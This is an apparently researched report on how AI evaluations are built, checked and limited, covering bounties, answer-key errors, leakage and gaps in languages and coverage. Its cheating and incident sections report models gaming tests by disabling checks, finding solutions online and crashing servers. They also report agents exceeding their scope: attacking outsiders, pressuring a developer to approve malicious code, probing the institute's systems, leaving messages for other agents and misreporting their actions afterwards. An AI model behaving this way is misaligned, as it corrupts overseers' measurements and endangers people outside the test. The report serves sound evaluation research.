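Prizes also affect which failures people look for. Gray Swan gave some prizes for the number of successes, which encouraged people to repeat an attack that worked, and others for being first to break a particular model on a particular behaviour. Its five leading participants tied on 924 "unique breaks" each, so speed decided their order. Palisade asked for novelty, which discourages repeats, but also judged entries on "viral potential". That suited its aim of raising public awareness of AI risks, but probably favoured vivid stories over dull failures that might matter more. Raising the reward does not solve this, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* warns that very large rewards can attract more superficial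 investigations and false reports, which somebody has to check.

Levermore still thought bounties were worth trying. They bring in people with different backgrounds from a company's own testers, reveal which kinds of failure are common, and help evaluators find talented recruits. Hunters may also have less reason than salaried staff to test a system leniently. But he expected AI bounties to achieve less than software ones. He was also not confident that they would stay beneficial as models became more capable, since a successful hunter might produce something dangerous.

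Levermore wanted an independent body to define dangerous abilities in advance and offer up to $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate one in a publicly available model. He estimated that a trial would need up to $500,000 and four months of staff time. With an outside organiser, the developer would no longer choose the scope or judge the entries, but Levermore still advised getting its cooperation, partly so that it would not ban participants from its models. The developers' 2026 biology bounties offer larger rewards than the early contests did, but the developers choose the questions and the participants.

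## How can anyone tell whether a test is any good?

Anyone who buys a test through a bounty or relies on an institute's published score has to judge whether the test works. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the basic requirement in its 2025 call for new benchmarks, which is that a high score should go with strong real-world performance and a low score with weak performance. Researchers call this "construct validity". It is hard to check directly, because it would be dangerous to test whether a model that passes a test about weapons can really help someone build one. Evaluators therefore look for faults that commonly spoil tests.

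### Seven common faults

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How an evaluator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Too low | Have experts answer the questions without seeing the key |
| Ambiguous instructions | Too low | Have someone who did not write the task attempt it |
| Loophole | Too high | Read the records of successful runs |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Compare scores on published and unpublished questions |
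| Weak elicitation | Too low | Read the failed runs, fix avoidable problems and rerun |
| Too few tasks | Too high or too low | Calculate the margin of error |
| Model recognises the test | Too high or too low | Change the signs that it is a test and keep the task the same |

Some of these faults push scores up and others push them down, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A wrong answer key is easiest to spot when the questions have factual answers, which questions in safety tests often lack. Anthropic describes such a test as checking whether the model did the right thing with a specific input, and gives the example of a user who asks about the appropriate dose of a drug. The user may mean no harm, but a bad answer could still cause harm. Sensible doctors could disagree about how much the model should say, in which case the answer key records its writer's opinion.

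Test answers can leak if a model trains on them, an agent looks them up during the test, or the developer holds a copy. Open Philanthropy pointed out that OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath benchmark when it reported its o3 model's score of 25%. That access made the score harder for outsiders to trust, though it doesn't show that o3 had seen the answers. Open Philanthropy wants authors to keep a representative set of questions hidden and measure the gap between scores on the published and hidden questions. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 published questions and 60% on 200 hidden ones. If the authors split the questions at random, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points, so leakage is the likely explanation.

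The number of tasks limits what even a clean score can show. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions. The score helps predict the model's results on similar questions from the same set, but it is unclear how well the ability carries over to other work. The 95% margin of error on that prediction is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 questions, and about 4 with 500. Running the same 50 questions many times gives a precise score for those 50, but it does little to improve predictions about other questions.

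Better elicitation usually raises scores and can raise them too far. METR advises evaluators to look for failures that a developer could easily fix and to correct for them. If an evaluator wrongly treats a real weakness as easily fixable, the test will overestimate the model's abilities. METR designed its procedure for a small, experienced team to complete within about a month, which is a long time if a developer allows only a few weeks before release.

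### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built by a paid crowd is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, started it in 2024 because leading models were getting nearly full marks on older exams. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly a thousand people contributed, and the finished exam has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics.

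The organisers tested each draft question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a second group of reviewers made the final selection. Reviewers did not have to check an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. After publication, the organisers paid members of the public to report errors.

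In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to compare the official answers with published research, and human experts checked a sample of the agent's conclusions. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers, give or take about 4 percentage points, conflicted with the published evidence. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it would be a solid rather than a gas.

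In response, the exam's organisers commissioned their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in these subjects. They also announced a version of the exam that they would keep correcting. The two figures measure slightly different things, since experts can disagree about an answer that no published paper contradicts. Even the lower figure is very high for an exam. It covers only some subjects, though, and answers in others, such as mathematics, may be easier to verify.

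Accepting only questions that current models get wrong helps to explain the errors. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 950 are sound and 50 have wrong answer keys. The models can answer 90% of the sound questions, so 95 of those get through. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so nearly all the faulty questions get through, say 48 of the 50. The filter has then kept 143 questions, of which 48, or 34%, are faulty, compared with 5% of those submitted.

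In general, suppose a share f of submissions are faulty, and that a faulty question defeats the models with probability a and a sound one with probability b. The faulty share after the filter is then fa / (fa + (1 − f)b). As models improve, b falls and a hardly changes. If the models in the example could answer 98% of the sound questions, only 19 sound questions would get through, and 72% of the surviving questions would be faulty. A bounty that uses this rule therefore needs stricter review each time the models get better.

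Review has to be thorough to remove most faulty questions. If reviewers in the first example caught half of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, 20% of the remaining questions would still be faulty. Five minutes is often too short to find a mistake in a question designed to be difficult for specialists. The prize money made faulty questions more likely, because contributors could keep revising a question until the models failed, and a subtle mistake would make them fail just as real difficulty would.

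The rule still had a purpose, since questions that every model can answer don't distinguish between models. But it would be better to use the same filter to flag questions that every model gets wrong, and treat them as suspect until a second expert has solved them without seeing the answer key. If several models give the same "wrong" answer, reviewers should check the key first.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as scores rise. When the exam came out, leading models scored below 10%, so a few hundred bad questions barely affected the comparison. But if 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will be marked right on only about 82% of them. A model that scores well above that has probably seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

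### What METR's quality levels add

METR deals with uneven quality by labelling its tasks. Its public collection gives each one a quality indicator, so that users know how much checking it has had. There are four levels:

| Level | What it adds | Extra cost | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Someone has written the task and its scoring | The author's time | The task may not run |
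| Working implementation | The task runs and produces a score | Some debugging and computing | The instructions may be unclear, or the score may reward the wrong thing |
| Quality check passed | Someone has looked for such faults | A skilled reviewer's time | The task may be much easier or harder than it looks |
| Human baseline | A person has worked through the whole task | At least as many skilled hours as the task takes | That person may be unusually fast or slow, and a model may find a loophole that people miss |

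The last step is by far the most expensive for long tasks. If people are paid a hypothetical $100 an hour, one attempt at a ten-hour task costs $1,000, and one attempt at a job of four 40-hour weeks costs $16,000. A single attempt also gives a poor estimate of how long the job normally takes, and three would cost $48,000. Only very long tasks now challenge the best models, so evaluators are most tempted to skip the human baseline for the tasks that matter most. METR acknowledged that its public collection had few difficult tasks.

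A human baseline shows that a task is possible, that its instructions make sense, and roughly how hard it is. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can cheat to get a good score. A person METR hires to fix a program has little reason to hunt for the file that contains the answer, but an AI agent may do so within minutes. That's why METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half only after reviewers read the model's runs. Labeling a task before a model attempts it can't replace reading those runs.

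### Cheating in official tests

Government institutes have these problems too. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the American institute CAISI reported that the institute had used an AI tool to search its old test records and found cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. Some models had found walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. On coding tasks, some had looked up later versions of the program they were supposed to fix, and others had switched off the checks that would have shown their repair did not work.

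Most of the cheating rates were low. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of runs contained a success that came from cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, CAISI found 0.1% with leaked solutions and 0.2% with tricks to game the scoring. But the figure was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Outsiders have examined the two public benchmarks for years but could not examine the internal one. That may explain part of the difference, though crashing a server may also be an easier trick to find.

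In July 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models attempted capture the flag challenges with set rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. A language model then read the records and marked any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

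These are rates of attempted cheating, so they can't be compared with CAISI's rates of successful cheating. They are also minimums, because the monitor could miss cases. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is larger than chance would usually produce in 475 runs, but the gaps among the three OpenAI models are not. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot.

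When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since a task that tells a model to hack one machine can leave it unclear whether the machine next to it is off limits. The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide, because it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

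AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating its staff recognise, but it can't rule out others. Manual review also takes time, which an evaluator may not have when a release is days away.

In one case in the study, which AISI published on 21 July, the institute had accidentally set the model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened the security of those systems.

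### The August 2026 incident report

Four days later, agents in another test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) began to act against real people. According to the institute, staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. They had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

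On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Within about an hour AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It then found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The software developer whom Mythos 5 had pressed to approve malicious code refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only somebody's vigilance had prevented it.

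Part of the cause was an ordinary mistake by AISI, which had set up the instructions wrongly in a number of runs. This led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. It was the second time within weeks that AISI had reported extreme behaviour on a task it had misconfigured. However, some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Its earlier security work had done much more to protect the institute from the agents than to protect everyone else.

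The incident also made the test less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and material they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators normally treat each run as a separate attempt, so the success rate means much less if one run can help the next.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It continued with other work. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity that week, after making three changes set out in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

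- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify giving agents access to the internet, and the simulated networks have finer controls over what agents can reach.
- **Monitoring.** AISI watches evaluations as they run and can block an action that goes beyond the task. In July it had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began.
- **Design.** Staff assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task is solvable in the intended way.

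The National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, which AISI describes as a first phase. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned in August that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards.

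The third change should make AISI's measurements better as well as safer, because an evaluator can't learn from an impossible task whether a model could do a possible one. The first change may make the measurements worse, because real attackers can use the whole internet, so an agent with restricted access may look less dangerous than it is. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic despite the controls, but it will have to show how much the controls lower scores, for example by running harmless tasks with and without them.

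### When a model thinks it is only a test

The agents' behaviour is hard to interpret because they may have believed that nothing they did was real. To investigate this, AISI recreated the test in a simulation with no real targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less strongly.

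Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, because the same kind of reasoning did not stop the attacks on real people in July. A belief that rests on bad reasons is also a poor safeguard, since a model could reach it whenever it was convenient. The recommendation seems right for deciding whether a model is safe to release. However, attacking people whom you believe to be imaginary is arguably no worse than shooting characters in a video game, and if so, the simulated attacks are weak evidence about how a model treats real people. Evaluators still cannot tell from them how often the model would attack if it were sure that its targets were real.

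Good behaviour is just as difficult to interpret, which is why AISI and Anthropic disagreed about the newer models that behaved better than Mythos 5. An evaluator can give a model two versions of a task that differ only in how many signs of a test they contain. If the model behaves better in the version with more signs, its ordinary test results overstate how well it behaves. If it behaves the same in both, either being tested does not affect its behaviour or it recognised both versions as tests.

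Removing all the signs of a test may be impossible. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an agent placed in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A public benchmark is even easier to recognise, because its questions may be in the training data. Private and realistic tasks help, but an environment that is too close to the real world may give the agent access to it, as the July incident showed. AISI now requires its environments to prevent harm however a model behaves, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

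### Who checks the checkers?

Much of what outsiders know about faults in official tests comes from the institutes themselves. CAISI searched its own records, and AISI reported its own incident and began to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour. They deserve credit for this, but a body that only examines itself can overlook faults it doesn't know how to look for. In August AISI said it also intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that they were still working out its scope.

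Scientists usually check a result by replicating it. AISI and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately, but in July 2026 they tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. Separate tests are more informative, because teams that share tasks also share the mistakes in them. If ten laboratories ran Humanity's Last Exam correctly, they would all get the same misleading chemistry score. FutureHouse learned more by comparing the answer key with the scientific literature than it would have by running the exam again.

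When evaluators publish their methods, other people can find faults in a test without running it. The Canadian safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about what a test is for and how it works, and withhold only details that could help someone cause harm or spoil the test. Its essay accompanied the first guidance for third-party evaluators agreed by the international network of institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, elicit a model's abilities, keep records and make results comparable. If evaluators follow it, readers will at least be able to tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of the settings, though a test's answer key may still be wrong.

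Private tests are the hardest to check and the ones governments rely on most to measure dangerous abilities. An institute could let specialists from another institute, under the same secrecy rules, draw 50 of its tasks at random, attempt them without the answer key and read transcripts of the models' attempts. If the specialists found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the tasks had faults of the kind they can detect. The institute could publish that figure without revealing any tasks.

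## Which risks, systems and people do the tests leave out?

A sound test can still miss the danger that matters. Showing that a model refuses to help with weapons when asked in English doesn't show whether it refuses in Telugu, whether a cheaper model refuses, or whether either model marks down job applicants because of their names. Coverage depends on which risks evaluators look for, which systems they test, and whose languages and circumstances the tests reflect.

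### Who looks for which risks

Governments decide what their institutes test. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, promised it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. The government dropped bias from the institute's work in February 2025. In a letter to MPs that month, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its concerns. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the safety institute's chair, said its focus had always been on security (Fortune, 2025). That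 is only partly right, since effects on society were one of the four areas it tested in 2024.

The American institute has a similar focus. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce said the institute's national security evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Some other institutes look at more ordinary problems. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak confidential information during 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started.

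Academics cover much of what the British and American institutes leave out. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap probably overstates the difference in effort, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. A study of bias was included because it measured bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped.

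Outsiders can't supply all the missing information, because only the developer knows how much electricity it used or what it paid its data workers. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned those workers' working conditions, and reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply since late 2023. One person at a developer told the researchers that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

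Public tests give much poorer coverage of the risks that institutes specialise in. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

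More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and an exam question can hardly show whether a model can copy itself. AISI does test for this ability, using a set of practical tasks it wrote for the purpose. The result still supports the institutes' choice to specialise, because developers and academics who rely on the standard public exams will learn nothing about loss of control.

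Some risks go untested because nobody has thought of them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that most of them test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Such a list can show whether a developer has fixed a known weakness, but it is unlikely to reveal a new kind of harm.

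### Systems that few people test

Institutes concentrate on frontier models, while academics mostly study popular ones. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders paid the most attention to American models, followed by Chinese ones. Outsiders cannot test models that a developer uses only internally unless the developer invites them. Less prominent models are easier to obtain, but few people choose to test them.

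The products that companies and public bodies build on these models are probably a much larger gap. Suppose a hospital takes a two-year-old model, connects it to its appointment system and tells it to put urgent patients first. The developer tested the model, but not with the hospital's instructions, records or patients. No safety institute will test the system, because the model is nowhere near the frontier. If the system regularly misjudges the urgency of symptoms that patients describe in broken English, the hospital may be the only organisation able to notice.

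In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people will deploy it. But many harms appear only after someone has built the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the use of AI in new domains and for novel tasks among the risks that evaluations miss.

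### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluation is developing around the wrong problems. They say current American plans for independent verification organisations, private evaluators that a government licenses or designates, mostly concern frontier developers and catastrophic risks. As an example, they cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A program that wrongly stops people's benefits, one family at a time, might never meet that threshold.

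Kalkar and colleagues object that this lets developers set the agenda and leaves everyone else without the evidence they need. In one survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. These organisations need to know what happens when their own staff and customers use a system, and they can't learn that from a test of the underlying model. For example, an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check.

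Even a public auditor can have difficulty checking a system in use. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not supply all of it on time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to have a duty to share information with whoever evaluates a deployed system.

All four authors work for organisations that are involved in AI evaluation and could gain business if governments took their advice. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

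The main reply is that experts are scarce and should work where the harm would be largest and hardest to undo. The release of an engineered virus can't be reversed, unlike a program's mistaken rejection of a job applicant, which the employer can reconsider. Kalkar and colleagues partly accept this, since their criteria for deciding which systems need independent checks include how severe and how reversible the harm would be.

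But where an expert should work depends on how much their tests would reduce a risk, as well as on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a team's work would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, saving 100 lives a year on average. If the team could instead prevent 20 deaths a year by finding faults in a medical chatbot, it should work on the epidemic. It should choose the chatbot if its epidemic work would reduce the risk by only a tenth as much, since that would save 10 lives a year. Nobody can estimate the effect of tests on rare catastrophes with much confidence, so people who agree about the value of a life can still disagree about what to test.

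The two kinds of work also compete less than the reply assumes, because they mostly need different experts, such as virologists to judge laboratory protocols and employment lawyers to help audit recruitment software. They do compete for money, political attention and engineers who are good at elicitation. It seems reasonable for the British and American institutes to concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, where they have secret knowledge, but that is no reason to delay checks on the systems hospitals and employers use.

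### Testing in more languages

The institutes' international network has published three joint tests. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of the benchmarks in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

One part of the second test, in February 2025, covered safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers accepted an average of 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though on privacy they were weaker in English than in some other languages.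 In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a buyer in Nairobi could not assume that they were about equally safe.

Translating a test is not enough to make it fit a new population. The Canadian institute checked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been wrong there.

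The third test, in July 2025, gave agents jobs in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, where one model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the other about 23%. A failed task did not always involve harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless jobs. With 156 tasks per language and a single run, chance alone could move a score by about 8 percentage points either way.

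The institutes also compared automated judges with human reviewers. The two disagreed on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated judges were usually too lenient. This is a serious obstacle to covering more languages, because evaluators most need automated judges where they have few human reviewers.

The second and third tests together covered only eleven languages in these strands. AfroBench, an academic benchmark, covers 64 African languages, but it measures models' performance rather than their safety.

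### Who controls the joint tests?

Adan and colleagues used these three exercises, along with twelve African evaluation projects, to study who controls evaluation. Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Power** covers who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, money and access to models.
- **Access** covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, and for how long.
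- **Adequacy** is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is supposed to inform.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluator can choose a target, run the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval.

The review began with more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

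| Who was in control | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the resources and all or part of the design | Kenya's work in two joint tests; a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound; an American study of medical AI | None or minimal in the joint tests; not assessed in the other two |
| Africans led the design but did not control the resources | The benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench; a critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Partial for the benchmarks; the other two ran no models |
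| Africans led the design and controlled at least some resources | Speech recognition at Sunbird AI in Uganda; a small language model at Lelapa AI in South Africa; SAfriSenti, a South African study of sentiment in tweets | High for Sunbird and SAfriSenti; partial for Lelapa |

More computers would not always have solved the problem. The ultrasound study used scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only one ordinary graphics card, yet the Spanish researchers did all the analysis. Sunbird needed about 20 hours on high-end processors. Independent work of this size can be fairly cheap, though testing a frontier agent costs far more.

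In the joint tests, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three exercises, as did the United States in the first and Japan in the second. Australia ran models in the second and third exercises without leading either, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran models in the third without leading it. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises.

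Running the tests is a large part of leading an exercise, so the fact that the leaders ran the models is less informative than Kenya's case. In the second exercise, Kenya's staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten of the 156 tasks, all on fraud. Singapore ran these ten tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running a model.

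Kenya widened the range of risks in the test but did not decide what counted as a failure. No public record shows that Kenya could run its ten tasks again on a new model. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test, receive direct access to the models and keep the right to reuse the tasks.

They also point out that the automated judges did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the test. India, for instance, has no institute in the network, though the test included Hindi and Telugu. But control over a test does not guarantee good scoring in one's own language. Japan helped lead the second exercise, yet the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, compared with no more than 5% in Kiswahili. The two exercises used different judges and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

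The study relies on documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so Kenya may have run tests that nobody recorded. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen to specialise in language work. The first report does not name the other members that contributed. Because two of the joint tests are also among the twelve African projects, the joint tests and the African projects are not wholly separate evidence for the same pattern. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could show whether Kenya wanted a larger role and could not get one.

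### Do bounties widen coverage?

Bounties can bring in people whom an institute would never hire, such as a bank's fraud investigator or a nurse who speaks Telugu. But the sponsor chooses the subject. AISI's bounty paid only for tests of autonomous agents, so even an excellent test for unfair hiring decisions would not have qualified. Gray Swan's contestants tried to produce 44 kinds of misbehaviour that the organisers had listed.

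Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting the rules of an evaluation and supplying material under those rules. A bounty usually lets outsiders do only the second, which puts them in much the same position as Kenya in the third joint test. Bounties may therefore produce more varied tests of the risks already on the sponsor's list without adding new risks to it.

A sponsor could change this by setting aside part of the prize money for harms it did not list. People who know the setting, such as patients or benefits advisers, could help judge the entries. The sponsor would receive more submissions it could not use, but it would learn what worries people outside its field.

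### Measuring what is missing

At present it is much easier to find out what evaluators have tested than what they have not. A public register could make the gaps visible. The fraud and leakage part of the third joint test might have this entry:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which system and version? | Not published; the report calls them Model A and Model B |
| In what use? | Agents with simulated tools and few safeguards |
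| For which risks? | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| In which languages? | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu |
| How thoroughly? | 156 tasks per language, one run each |
| What could have gone wrong? | Translation errors, ambiguous tasks and unrealistic tools |
| What did the test leave out? | Real tools, other risks and other languages |

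The missing version is a serious gap because a hospital in Nairobi wanting to use the Kiswahili results could not tell whether they applied to its own system.

Much of the information about what tests leave out should already exist. Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to state the system's version, its permitted and excluded uses, and anything the evaluator did not review. They would also let evaluators conclude that there is too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends that benchmarks state which risks they exclude.

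With enough entries in the register, anyone could calculate how much the tests cover. If it listed 10 risks, 30 languages and 20 systems, there would be 6,000 combinations. The second joint test covered five kinds of harm in ten languages on two models, which is at most 100 combinations, or less than 2% of the total. Testing all 6,000 would be wasteful, because some matter far more than others. It would be better to weight each combination by the number of people affected and the severity of the harm, then calculate the share of the total weight that evaluators had tested. People who worry most about catastrophes would choose different weights from people who worry most about everyday harms, so the raw entries should be public and readers should be able to apply their own weights.

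A simple count would also tempt evaluators to fill gaps with quick, poor tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that agent safety benchmarks can lead to contradictory conclusions, partly because they measure safety in different ways. The register would therefore need to record how each evaluator tested a system, and mark an entry as out of date when the developer changes the model. For weapons risks, it could show that a broad area needs work without revealing to attackers which safeguard nobody has checked.

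A register cannot include risks that nobody has thought of. Reports of real incidents could suggest new entries, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may favour cases that attract publicity. A harm that mainly affects Kiswahili speakers is less likely to reach an English-language database, so whoever keeps the register would need to collect reports in other languages too.

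## What can researchers check without a developer's permission?

Anyone can help fill the gaps in coverage. A person with a credit card can buy access to most leading models through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, and can download the open-weight ones. No developer has to approve the plan or see the results before publication, so these outsiders are largely free to reach their own conclusions. However, they can't see inside the company, and they often lack a clear legal right to do the work.

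### What an ordinary account allows

The simplest check is to rerun a published benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and publishes its task definitions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each test's weight in the company's index, how often the company repeats the test and whether its questions are private. Coding tests make up 25% of the index, and a reader who cares only about coding can ignore the others.

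When researchers rerun a developer's benchmark, they sometimes get a very different score. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath. When it released the model the following April, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power, a better scaffold or a different set of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI invented its figure. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December, so customers who bought o3 because of the reported score did not get the model that scored 25%.

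Outsiders can also write new test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand problems to match a popular public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The accuracy of the leading models of the time barely fell.

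Epoch made a similar check with a video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest difficulty of Slay the Spire, which is almost ten years old, and 35% at the hardest difficulty of its 2026 sequel. The figures are not directly comparable because the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier, but the model clearly was not relying only on what people had written about the old game.

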